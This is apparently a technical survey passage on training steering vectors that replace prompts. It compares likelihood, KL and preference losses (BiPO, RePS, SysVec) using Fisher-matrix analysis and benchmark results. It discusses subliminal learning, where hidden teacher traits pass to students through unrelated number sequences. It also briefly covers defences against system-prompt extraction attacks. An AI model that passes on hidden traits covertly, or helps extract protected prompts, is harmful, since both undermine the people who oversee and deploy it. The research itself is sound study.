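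## Why sampled tokens need more data than full distributions

When the training text is an unfiltered sample from the teacher, the likelihood loss and the KL loss have the same best intervention. But with limited text, they can lead to very different results, because the likelihood loss uses only one sampled token at each position. The difference is hard to measure with a prompted teacher, since nobody knows which vector training should find. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* by steering the teacher with a known vector.

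The question comes from research on subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated text. Experiments typically use 10,000 or more number sequences, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that larger independent datasets make the trait easier to detect in the student. Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. A small dataset may contain too little information about the trait, in which case even the teacher's exact probabilities wouldn't help. Or the randomness of the sampled tokens may obscure the information, in which case exact probabilities should help a lot.

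### A teacher with a known vector

The setup builds on *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026). Chen and colleagues first train a vector $\Delta_T$ on 50 question-answer pairs to make the model name a particular animal. They add it at every token, in all layers except the first two and the last two, and cap its length so that its effects stay roughly linear. The steered model then writes number sequences that never mention the animal. They do this for five animals (cat, dog, eagle, lion and raven) in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

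The student is the same frozen model with its own vector, initialized to zero, in the same layers. This vector can therefore match $\Delta_T$ exactly, and its cosine similarity to $\Delta_T$ measures how close training gets. Both losses use the same sequences of numbers.

At the start of training, the two losses have almost the same gradient, with a cosine similarity near 1, so sampling noise barely affects it. A single step on either loss gives a vector with low similarity to $\Delta_T$. After many steps, the KL loss recovers $\Delta_T$ almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences, so those sequences contain enough information to identify the vector. The likelihood loss recovers it much less accurately, even from tens of thousands of sequences. It remains unclear why noise that barely affects the initial gradient has such a large effect on the final result.

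### The Fisher matrix and the first step

The *Fisher matrix* describes how sensitive the model's next-token probabilities are to small changes in the steering vector. This sensitivity varies by direction, and the *curvature* $\lambda$ of a direction measures it. Moving the vector a small distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction causes a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2$ from the original distribution. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) likewise defines the Fisher matrix as the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. Below, steep directions are those with high curvature, and flat directions are those with low curvature.

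To see how the matrix enters the gradient, take one position in a number sequence. Let $p_0$ and $p_T$ be the next-token distributions of the unsteered model and the teacher, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the steering vector. The gradient of the KL loss for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so the first training step moves the student's vector along

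$$J^\top (p_T - p_0).$$

If $\Delta_T$ is short, it changes the logits by about $J\Delta_T$. The softmax converts this into a change in probabilities of about $\Lambda J \Delta_T$, where $\Lambda = \mathrm{Diag}(p_0) - p_0 p_0^\top$. Substituting this for $p_T - p_0$ gives

$$J^\top \Lambda J\, \Delta_T = F \Delta_T,$$

where $F = J^\top \Lambda J$ is the Fisher matrix at that position. Averaging over positions gives the Fisher matrix for the whole dataset.

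The likelihood loss replaces $p_T$ with a vector that has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. These vectors average to $p_T$ over many samples, so the gradient of the likelihood loss also approaches $F\Delta_T$. The two gradients therefore agree with each other. They differ from $\Delta_T$ because multiplying by $F$ stretches its steep components and shrinks its flat ones.

Suppose the vector has a component of 0.1 in a steep direction with $\lambda = 1$ and another component of 0.1 in a flat direction with $\lambda = 0.01$. The first step moves 100 times as far in the steep direction as in the flat one, and its cosine similarity with the true vector is 0.71. With 99 such flat directions instead of one, the similarity would be 0.20.

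Chen and colleagues test this by estimating $F$ from 30,000 number sequences written by the unsteered model, then partly undoing the effect of $F$ on the first gradient. The gradient's similarity to $\Delta_T$ rises substantially for every animal. They choose the amount of correction by looking at $\Delta_T$, so this isn't a usable training method, but it is good evidence that $F$ causes the distortion. Blank and colleagues had already found that gradients on number sequences from a cat-loving teacher have a small but consistent component along the difference-of-means vector for cats. The Fisher account predicts such a component, because $F$ can shrink parts of a vector but can't reverse them.

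### How repeated steps amplify the noise

Gradient descent gradually removes the distortion. With learning rate $\eta$, each step on the KL loss removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, the share of the teacher's component that the student has recovered is

$$\phi_k(\lambda) = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k.$$

Steep directions recover quickly and flat ones slowly. A direction with zero curvature never recovers, like the second coordinate in the earlier two-token example.

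Sampled tokens add an error to the gradient that is zero on average but fixed for any given dataset. If the $N$ training tokens are roughly independent, its variance in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is about $\lambda/N$. In flat directions the gradient noise is therefore small. But to recover a flat component, gradient descent has to add up many tiny steps, which in effect divides the gradient by $\lambda$. The noise gets divided by $\lambda$ too, so after many steps its variance in the student's vector approaches

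$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{\lambda^2} = \frac{1}{N\lambda}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ tokens, this is 0.0001 in the steep direction of the example and 0.01 in the flat one. The table shows both directions for a learning rate of 0.5. "Typical noise" is the standard deviation.

| | Steep ($\lambda = 1$) | Flat ($\lambda = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| Component of the teacher's vector | 0.1 | 0.1 |
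| First gradient, without noise | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Typical noise in the first gradient | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Share recovered after 10 steps | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| Share recovered after 1,000 steps | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical noise in the vector after many steps | 0.01 | 0.1 |

From the start of training, the noise in the flat direction is as large as the signal, but it barely affects the gradient's direction because the steep component is a hundred times larger. By the end of training, the flat component has grown to its full size, and the noise has grown with it.

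Training on sampled tokens therefore has a best stopping point. The expected squared error in a direction where the teacher's component is $\delta$ is

$$\big(1 - \phi_k(\lambda)\big)^2 \delta^2 + \frac{\phi_k(\lambda)^2}{N\lambda}.$$

More steps reduce the first term and increase the second. In the flat direction of the example, the error is 0.01 before training and returns to 0.01 if training continues indefinitely. It is lowest, at 0.005, after about 138 steps, when training has recovered half the component. Doubling the data to 20,000 tokens moves the best stopping point to about 219 steps. Extra passes over the same data can't move it, because they repeat the same sampling errors.

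### The measured stopping points

Chen and colleagues trained cat vectors in Qwen for 1,000 steps on datasets of 500 to 16,000 sequences. They divided the Fisher directions into 64 groups, each with an equal share of the teacher's squared length, and averaged the relative squared error over the groups. A student vector of zero has an error of 1 on this measure.

| Sequences | Steps at which the likelihood loss gave the lowest error |
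|---|---|
| 500 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 190 |
| 2,000 | 330 |
| 4,000 | 560 |
| 8,000 | 880 |

Each doubling of the number of sequences multiplies the best number of steps by 1.6 to 1.9. If that continued, the best number of steps for 16,000 sequences would be more than the 1,000 in the experiment.

With 500 sequences, the error had risen to 2.756 by step 1,000, so the student's vector was much further from the teacher's than when it started at zero. Its direction could still be partly right. For example, if the student had fully recovered the teacher's vector and all the error were perpendicular noise, the cosine similarity between the two vectors would be about 0.52. The error under the KL loss kept falling over the same steps.

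In a longer run with the KL loss on 500 sequences, Chen and colleagues measured recovery separately for flat and steep directions. After 10,000 steps, the student had recovered 0.77 of the teacher's component in the flattest group of directions and 0.99 in the steepest. This unevenness barely changes the vector's direction, since the cosine similarity with the teacher's vector would be above 0.99 if recovery varied only between these two values and there were no other error. The formula for $\phi_k$ predicted the student's vector well, with a cosine similarity of 0.969, but somewhat overestimated how fast flat directions recover. The formula treats $F$ as constant, whereas the real matrix changes as the vector grows.

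In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared sampling repeatedly from a fixed pool of 500 prompts with adding new prompts, using the same total number of sequences. Both worked equally well. If small datasets lacked information about the trait, new prompts should have helped more, so this supports the noise explanation.

Recovery was worse in Gemma than in Qwen. For all five animals, more of Gemma's teacher vector than Qwen's lay in relatively flat directions, as the account predicts. But the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways.

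### Is it only noise?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar pattern without a known vector. They fine-tuned small Pythia models to prefer an animal, then trained students on their own text using reverse KL over the full vocabulary. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 texts. The students also needed fewer training steps than students trained on sampled tokens.

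However, Tang and colleagues also show that full distributions can contain information about the teacher that the sampled text lacks. A teacher with a preference for bears may give the word "bear" extra probability in the middle of unrelated text, and a KL loss trains the student to match that probability even if the word never appears. They tested this with a forward KL over the teacher's ten most probable tokens. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer of the preference, though it stayed above the baseline.

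In the known-vector experiment, the number sequences contain no animal words, so they can't show how probable those words were. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the losses entirely to sampling noise and don't report removing animal words from the KL loss. Some of the KL loss's advantage could come from the probabilities of those words. That wouldn't explain why the stopping points moved with the amount of data under the likelihood loss alone.

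Transfer can also depend on the optimiser. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which Chen and colleagues use. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent on LoRA students reached a low loss without passing on the teacher's preference, while Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, did pass it on. They traced the failure to a few parameters with very large gradients. Morgulis and Hewitt, as well as Tang and colleagues, got transfer with plain gradient descent at much higher learning rates. The Fisher account may explain why a low loss isn't enough. Flat directions contribute little to the loss, so it can fall almost to its minimum while they are still far from recovered.

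### Recovering the vector and matching the output

Large errors in the vector need not mean large errors in the output. This follows from the same formulas, although Chen and colleagues don't draw the conclusion themselves. An error with variance $1/(N\lambda)$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ adds, on average,

$$\frac{1}{2}\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N\lambda} = \frac{1}{2N}$$

to the KL divergence. The curvature cancels, so each direction adds the same small amount. Qwen's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so with 100,000 training tokens the total is at most about 0.018 nats per token. By comparison, the cat prompt in Blank and colleagues' experiment changed the model's loss on number sequences by 0.141 nats per token.

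But this calculation applies only to text like the training text. Subliminal learning trains on numbers and tests on questions about animals. A direction that barely affects the next digit may have a large effect on the answer to "What is your favourite animal?", so noise in that direction that was harmless during training could change the answer. Someone replacing a flattery prompt would normally train and use the vector on similar conversations, so sampled tokens should do relatively better there.

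Studies that train and test on the same kind of task find smaller differences between the losses. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared them for a student learning from a teacher with past experience in its context. On average, training on sampled tokens recovered 84.2% of the benefit of having that experience in context, and training on full distributions recovered 82.0%. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) found full distributions ahead by 2.0 and 2.7 points on two measures. However, its sampled-token method sampled tokens from the student and used the teacher's probabilities as a reward, rather than using the likelihood loss.

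The gain from full distributions may also depend on how predictable the text is. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports training a small GPT-2 model either on the actual next words of web text or on a larger GPT-2 model's full distributions. The small model reached the same loss in fewer steps when trained on full distributions, and the saving was largest on text where the next word was hardest to predict. A single word reveals less about the distribution in such text. But the words came from the web rather than from the larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate sampling noise.

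### KL and squared error in the same terms

The same mathematics helps compare the KL loss with activation matching. Chen and colleagues tested only the likelihood and KL losses, so the comparison below is a derivation, not a finding of their study.

Suppose the steered model's activation differs from the teacher's by a small error $e$ at the layer where the intervention acts, and later layers are otherwise the same in both models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove that a small change in an intermediate activation changes the output by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}e^\top G e$, where $G$ is the Fisher matrix for that activation. Splitting $e$ into components $e_i$ along directions with curvatures $\lambda_i$ gives

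$$\text{squared error} = \sum_i e_i^2, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2.$$

KL is therefore a squared error that weights each direction by its effect on the output, whereas squared error at the intervention layer weights all directions equally. Suppose an intervention can correct either an error of 1 in a direction with $\lambda = 1$ or an error of 2 in a direction with $\lambda = 0.01$. Correcting the larger error reduces the squared error more, by 4 rather than 1, but correcting the smaller one reduces the KL more, by 0.5 rather than 0.02.

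The weights can be extremely unequal. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the highest curvature was about ten million times the lowest. The effective number of directions that influenced the output was between 2% and 17% of the total, depending on the layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2% at early and middle layers, although they examined only the 50 strongest directions in those models. These figures are for individual contexts, and averaging over many contexts would make the curvatures less unequal.

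Wang and colleagues also tested whether the weighting matters for steering. They changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words changed. When they replaced $G$ with equal weights, this side effect was typically 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small and 1.8 and 2.5 times as large at the early and middle layers of the larger models. The benefit of using $G$ was no longer significant at the deepest layers they tested in the larger models, where the curvatures were closer to equal.

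The weighting also changes which constant vector is best for copying a prompt. If the prompt shift at token $t$ is $\Delta_t$ and the Fisher matrix there is $F_t$, squared error gives the plain average of the shifts, while KL for small errors gives

$$v = \Big(\sum_t F_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t F_t \Delta_t,$$

provided the inverse exists. This is an average that gives more weight to tokens and directions with more influence on the output. The two-token example showed the same tendency. Forward KL chose 1.67 instead of the plain average of 2, because the teacher was already nearly certain of "yes" at the token with the larger shift, so errors there mattered less.

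When an exact copy exists, both losses have the same best vector, and equal weighting is an advantage. In the known-vector experiment, the teacher's activation at the first steered layer equals the unsteered activation plus $\Delta_T$. Subtracting the unsteered activation from the teacher's on a single token would recover the vector exactly, without training. Chen and colleagues couldn't use this shortcut because they wanted to know what a student can learn from the teacher's outputs. But someone replacing a prompt has full access to the teacher's activations.

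Heyman and Vandeputte sum squared errors over later layers, which removes the equal weighting. Errors that those layers amplify count for more, whether or not they affect the output.

### When the teacher has a prompt instead

The steered student can copy its teacher exactly because both models have the same kind of intervention. It may not be able to copy a prompted teacher exactly, because there may be no vector that reproduces the prompt's effect. In that case, the KL loss still removes the sampling noise, but it leaves an error that more data can't remove. Chen and colleagues did not test traits from system prompts or students that learn through LoRA or full fine-tuning.

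Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector on 10,000 number sequences with the likelihood loss and recovered steering vectors with high cosine similarity in four models. In preliminary experiments, they also tried sequences from teachers with a system prompt, but the method did not succeed. They don't say how they judged this, and a prompted teacher has no original vector to compare with.

The failure could mean that one vector can't replace those prompts, or that the prompts' effects on number sequences were too weak to stand out from the noise. The noise variance $1/(N\lambda)$ doesn't depend on the strength of the teacher's vector, so stronger steering is easier to recover. Morgulis and Hewitt steered as strongly as they could while the model still completed the task, which may be why the likelihood loss worked for them on steered data. Training the same vector on the prompted teacher's full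 distributions would help separate the two explanations. If the KL on new number sequences stayed high after training converged, the vector would be the limit, not the sampled tokens.

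## Training on preferences between responses

The losses so far train the steered model to match or predict a target. A preference loss instead takes two responses to the same question and rewards the model for making one more probable relative to the other. It comes from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train a model's weights on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Turning a prompt into pairs

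A steering prompt can supply the pairs. The frozen model answers each question once with the prompt and once without it. The answer written with the prompt, $y'$, is preferred to the answer written without it, $y$. Researchers can instead generate the rejected answer under the opposite prompt, such as an instruction to criticise the user. This increases the contrast between the two answers, but training then also moves the vector away from whatever is peculiar to the opposite prompt, as happens with a difference of means.

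A pair records only which answer was preferred, so the vector can pick up any feature that regularly distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. If flattering answers also tend to be longer, training may produce a vector that lengthens replies. If the model ignored the prompt, both answers in the pair are neutral and the preference between them is arbitrary.

### BiPO

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced *bi-directional preference optimization* (BiPO) because they were dissatisfied with contrastive activation addition. In one test, they asked a Llama model whether to keep the discovery of buried gold secret, and appended the answer "(A)", which meant keeping it secret. Even with a wealth-seeking vector applied, the model went on to recommend honesty. The researchers concluded that the activation at the answer letter may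 not represent the behaviour the letter stands for. BiPO therefore trains on pairs of complete responses, one showing the target behaviour and the other its opposite.

Let $p_v$ be the model with the vector $v$ added at one layer, and $p_0$ the unsteered model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BiPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta\left(\log\frac{p_{dv}(y' \mid x)}{p_0(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

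The first fraction measures how much steering has raised the probability of the winning response, and the second does the same for the losing one. The unsteered model in the denominators is the *reference model*. The number $\beta$ scales the difference to give the *margin*, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls from 0.693 at a margin of 0 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but it never reaches zero.

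The sign $d$ is $1$ or $-1$, drawn at random for each batch of training pairs. When it is $-1$, training subtracts the vector and swaps the winner and the loser. The same vector can then strengthen a behaviour when added and reverse it when subtracted. This is useful for adjusting a personality trait, but it adds a requirement that copying a prompt doesn't need, since a prompt doesn't determine what subtracting its effect should do.

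### RePS and the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that the reference model holds steering back when the wanted behaviour is unusual. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable for the unsteered model, so they see no reason to keep the steered model close to it. (The lead author also led the work on AxBench.)

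Suppose that a neutral answer and a steered one each have 100 tokens, that the unsteered model gives them log-probabilities of -50 and -250, and that steering narrows the gap from 200 nats to 150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Wu and colleagues used for BiPO, the margin is $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ and the loss is close to zero, although the steered answer is still 150 nats less probable than the neutral one. BiPO's loss depends on how much the gap has changed from its starting value, so it becomes too small to drive much further training long before the steered answer becomes likely.

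The reference probabilities are constants, though, and never pull the vector back towards zero. They only affect how soon the gradient fades.

*Reference-free Preference Steering* (RePS) leaves them out of the margin. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RePS}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta^+) + \log\sigma(\Delta^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y'|}\log p_{\alpha v}(y' \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\alpha v}(y \mid x),$$

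$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y|}\log p_{\varnothing}(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y'|}\log p_{\varnothing}(y' \mid x).$$

In $\Delta^+$, the model runs with the vector added at strength $\alpha$, and the steered response should score higher than the other response. Each log-probability is divided by the response's length, $|y'|$ or $|y|$, to give an average per token, so that a response's length alone doesn't lower its score.

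In $\Delta^-$, the neutral response should win, and the model runs with the vector's direction removed:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

If an activation extends 3 units along the direction, this operation removes those 3 units, but it does not change an activation that extends the opposite way. The second term thus trains the direction so that removing it suppresses the behaviour.

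The weights $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ put more emphasis on a winning response that the unsteered model finds improbable:

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p_0(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y' \mid x),\, 1\big),$$

with $y$ and $y'$ exchanged for $\beta^-$. Training therefore still needs the unsteered model's probabilities, despite the method's name.

These weights can be so large that RePS hardly works as a preference loss. In the example above, $\beta^+$ is 200 and $\Delta^+$ starts at $200 \times (-2.5) + 0.5$, or about -500. At that value the loss is nearly linear in $\Delta^+$, and its gradient weights raising the steered response's average log-probability 200 times as heavily as lowering the neutral response's. For such pairs, the first term of the published formula amounts to a likelihood loss with a slight penalty on the neutral response. The term gives the two responses similar weight only if the unsteered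 model assigns them about equal probability.

RePS samples the strength $\alpha$ at random during training, from 2 to 20 for the Gemma-2 models and from 20 to 200 for Gemma-3. Wu and colleagues explain that a vector has to be large relative to the activations to have an effect, and that without preset strengths, the right size has to be learned during training. Sampling the strength also made the scores vary much less between training settings.

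### Why a preference is not a target

Neither preference loss includes the teacher's probabilities. If training makes the steered model exactly as likely to flatter as the prompted teacher, the KL loss is zero, but a preference loss can still fall by making flattery more likely. This is why the preference vector in the two-token example had to be stopped by hand.

BiPO's loss can fall even when the winning response becomes less probable. Suppose the winning response's log-probability falls from -100 to -110 while the losing response's falls from -60 to -90. BiPO's loss falls because the gap has moved 20 nats in favour of the winning response. But the steered model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write that response, so a likelihood loss on it would have increased.

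There is an important exception. If the pairs are unfiltered samples, flattering answers sometimes turn up on the losing side, because the unsteered model occasionally flatters and the prompted one occasionally doesn't. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the winner is

$$\frac{p_T(a)\,p_0(b)}{p_T(a)\,p_0(b) + p_T(b)\,p_0(a)},$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution over whole responses. The BiPO loss with $d$ fixed at 1 is smallest when $\sigma$ of the margin equals this probability for every pair of answers. Solving for the steered model gives

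$$p_v(y) \propto p_0(y)\left(\frac{p_T(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is the teacher's distribution. Preference training then has the same optimum as the KL loss, if the intervention is flexible enough to reach it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the prompt's effect on the log-odds by ten.

For example, suppose each reply is one word that either flatters or doesn't. The plain model flatters 20% of the time, and the prompted teacher does so 80% of the time.

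| Training | Probability of flattering at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reference model, $\beta = 1$ | 0.80 |
| Reference model, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.98 |
| Reference model, $\beta = 0.1$ | above 0.999 |
| No reference model, $\beta = 1$ | 0.94 |
| Any of these, filtered so that flattery always wins | approaches 1 |

A reference model can make preference training faithful to the teacher, but only with the right $\beta$ and noisy pairs. Filtering removes the noise, and a small dataset can have the same effect without a filter because each long response appears only once, so it is always preferred or always rejected. A vector with thousands of coordinates may be able to satisfy a few hundred such pairs, in which case minimizing the loss can push the model past the teacher.

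In practice, several things stop training before the behaviour becomes extreme. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, to about 1/75 of its initial size at a margin of 5. All the preference experiments described here use AdamW, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so the shrinking gradient slows training less than that figure suggests. Weight decay, which shrinks the vector a little at each step, gives a firmer limit, but Wu and colleagues set it to zero. Eventually, a vector that grows too long also damages the text, which makes the winning response less probable.

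Researchers can also stop training early or reduce the strength afterwards. Wu and colleagues used a judge's score to choose between 6, 12 and 18 passes through the data, and then to choose the strength. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) trained a vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user. They limited its strength to between -1 and 1. In a test with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily over that range, with no significant linear trend in coherence.

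These limits make overshooting manageable, but none of them makes the steered model match the teacher. To get a faithful copy through early stopping, a researcher would have to measure the teacher's behaviour and stop training when the steered model matched it. Many users won't want a faithful copy. If a prompt produces flattery only 80% of the time and the user wants it every time, producing it more often than the teacher does is an improvement. Heyman and Vandeputte filter their training data for the same reason.

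### RePS against the likelihood loss

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench concepts with four instruction-tuned Gemma models. They used 500 concepts in each of four Gemma-2 settings and 100 concepts for the larger Gemma-3 models, with 72 training pairs per concept. In one pair for the concept of online gambling, the question was about minor noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The winning response compared the houses to slot machines and roulette chips, while the losing one was a plain list. GPT-4o mini wrote the winning responses, so the experiment can't show how well RePS copies a prompted teacher.

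Wu and colleagues otherwise compared the losses carefully. They searched the same number of training settings for each loss, and the likelihood loss also used sampled strengths. The table gives AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, for a single steering vector. Another language model wrote the prompts, which could include worked examples.

| Model and layer | Prompt | BiPO | Likelihood | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
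| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beat the likelihood loss in every row, by 7% to 14% on Gemma-2 and by 1% to 3% on Gemma-3. Each result comes from a single training run. When Wu and colleagues repeated runs on a small development set, the best scores differed by up to 0.05, more than either difference on Gemma-3. The reported scores average over 100 concepts, so they should vary less, but the Gemma-3 results are still only weak evidence that RePS is better.

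RePS also scored consistently higher when the intervention was LoRA. With LoReFT, which makes low-rank changes to the activations of a few prompt tokens, the likelihood loss scored slightly higher in one Gemma-2 setting and clearly higher on Gemma-3-12B (0.714 to 0.651).

Prompting beat the RePS vector everywhere except at layer 10 of the smallest model, where the prompt scored low. This fits the idea that overshooting helps where prompts are weak. But on the same model, LoReFT at both layers and LoRA at layer 10 also beat the prompt when trained with the likelihood loss, so a preference loss isn't necessary to beat a weak prompt.

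The vectors from the two losses had high cosine similarity, as one would expect if RePS mostly acts as a likelihood loss. But they failed differently when applied too strongly. In Wu and colleagues' example, the RePS vector produced gushing sentence fragments and the likelihood vector produced repeated words and commas, although the judge's fluency scores followed similar trends for both. The likelihood vectors were better at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

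### Suppressing a concept

Wu and colleagues tested suppression by applying the same vectors at negative strengths, on questions rewritten to bring out the concept. They reversed the concept score so that a response earned full marks for avoiding the concept. RePS scored 1.04 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.03 on Gemma-3-27B, against 0.91 and 0.94 for the likelihood loss. The likelihood loss scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than RePS in the four Gemma-2 settings. Prompting the model to avoid the concept scored higher than both losses in every setting, from 1.26 to 1.45.

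The Gemma-2 results are surprising because only RePS has a term for suppression. One possible reason is that training removes the direction from the activation, while the test subtracts a fixed multiple of the vector even where the concept is absent. Wu and colleagues tried training without the suppression term on their development set and decided to keep it.

Vectors did better relative to prompts on 20 concepts that are closer to formatting rules, such as using emojis or answering only in Spanish. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector scored 1.10 for suppressing these concepts, compared with 0.82 for the better of two prompts. Vectors were effective against emojis, exclamation marks and particular languages, but less so against the past tense and the passive voice. Wu and colleagues suggest that features far from the model's usual style give the vector more to learn from.

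### The loss or the strength?

BiPO's very low scores could be due as much to its training strength as to its reference model. RePS dropped the reference model, but it also changed the weights, the length normalisation and the suppression term, and it sampled strengths, while BiPO trained at a fixed strength of 1. Bao and colleagues report in their 2026 work on prompt-only steering vectors that training at a fixed strength of 1 fails to produce effective vectors.

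Bao and colleagues say that earlier preference losses made vectors more effective, but they call the likelihood loss a common choice. Their procedure trains a vector's strength along with its direction and can use any loss. They show that the learning rates for strength and direction should scale inversely with each other as models get wider, so that neither dominates the training.

Learning the strength this way would make overshooting a bigger problem. With RePS, the vector can be too long because a later search picks the strength, so only the direction has to be right. If the trained strength is final, any overshoot stays in the steered model. A likelihood loss on the teacher's text is safer in this respect, because the loss rises when the model goes past the teacher's probabilities.

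### SysVec, a system prompt as a vector

*You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025) is the clearest test of a preference loss as a replacement for a prompt. It introduces SysVec, which replaces a chatbot's whole system prompt with one vector, so that the text is no longer in the context for users to extract. The winning response comes from the model with its system prompt and the losing response from the same model without it. The loss is the BiPO formula, including its reference model, with $d$ fixed at 1, so it never trains the reverse direction.

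The researchers took system prompts from five ChatGPT applications, including a Dungeons & Dragons game master, a tutor who explains machine learning in childlike metaphors, and a chatbot that speaks as a Stoic philosopher. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions for each application, 800 for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4o also scored each answer for how well it followed the original system prompt and answered the question. The table gives average scores for Llama-3-8B.

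| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| System prompt in the context | 7.35 |
| SysVec | 7.32 |
| Soft prompt, trained until it stopped improving | 6.41 |
| LoRA, trained until it stopped improving | 5.84 |
| No system prompt | 3.49 |

SysVec recovered 99% of the prompt's benefit on this measure. With SysVec, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B also came close to their prompted scores. On new test questions written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, SysVec scored 0.23, 0.08 and 0.37 points below the text prompt on the three models, so the vectors depend slightly on the style of the training questions.

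The soft prompt (a sequence of trained input vectors as long as the original system prompt) and the LoRA weights were both trained with an ordinary supervised loss. *You Can't Steal Nothing* attributes part of SysVec's lead to its loss, which concentrates on the differences that the system prompt makes. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the intervention and the loss. It does show that steering can be effective with a reference model. SysVec's winning responses came from the model itself, so they were probably much less improbable than GPT-4o mini's gambling metaphors. A reference model should cause less trouble with such pairs.

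This measures faithfulness in behaviour only coarsely. The judge checks an answer against the system prompt's instructions, not against the answer the prompted model would have given. Two models could also reach the same average while doing well on different questions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested SysVec independently, with less favourable results. On a benchmark built from real system prompts, SysVec and a similar method protected the prompts but reduced usability. The researchers' own method had over 33% higher usability on average, but it has the advantage of keeping the text of the system prompt in the context. The two evaluations of SysVec used different prompts and scores, and in each case the researchers were promoting their own method. SysVec's near-perfect result on five applications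 may therefore not extend to system prompts in general.

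## The same data and intervention trained with different losses

Heyman and Vandeputte come closer to isolating the loss than SysVec, whose tests changed the intervention and the loss together. They train each intervention twice on the same responses, once to match the prompted activations and once with the likelihood loss, and test both versions on Persona Vectors, IFEval and AxBench. The interventions are constant or token-dependent and act at one layer or at all of them. For constant vectors at one layer, they also report results for a difference of means.

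### Persona traits

The persona scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the three test traits. To compare methods at equal coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte search for strengths that bring coherence close to 80, then interpolate between the nearest two to estimate the trait score at exactly 80. The search makes the original length of constant vectors irrelevant, so the table below compares only their directions. It covers constant vectors added to the response tokens at one layer.

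| Trait score at coherence 80 | Difference of means | Likelihood | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |

Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that training a vector to match activations works better than training it on likelihood, and that both work better than a difference of means. Only the smallest model's results clearly fit that order. The two trained vectors tie in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference of means does best in Qwen. With 200 answers per trait, the small gaps in Qwen could be noise.

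The ranking of the methods in Qwen also depends on the level of coherence. At the same coherence as the prompted model, the difference of means drops to 34.8, while the likelihood vector scores 52.3 and the activation-matching vector 50.5. In both Llama models at this level, activation matching ranks first and the difference of means again ranks last.

Letting the strength vary by token raised every score in the table. With this change, activation matching scored highest in all three models, by 9 points in Llama-3.2-3B and by less than 2 in the other two.

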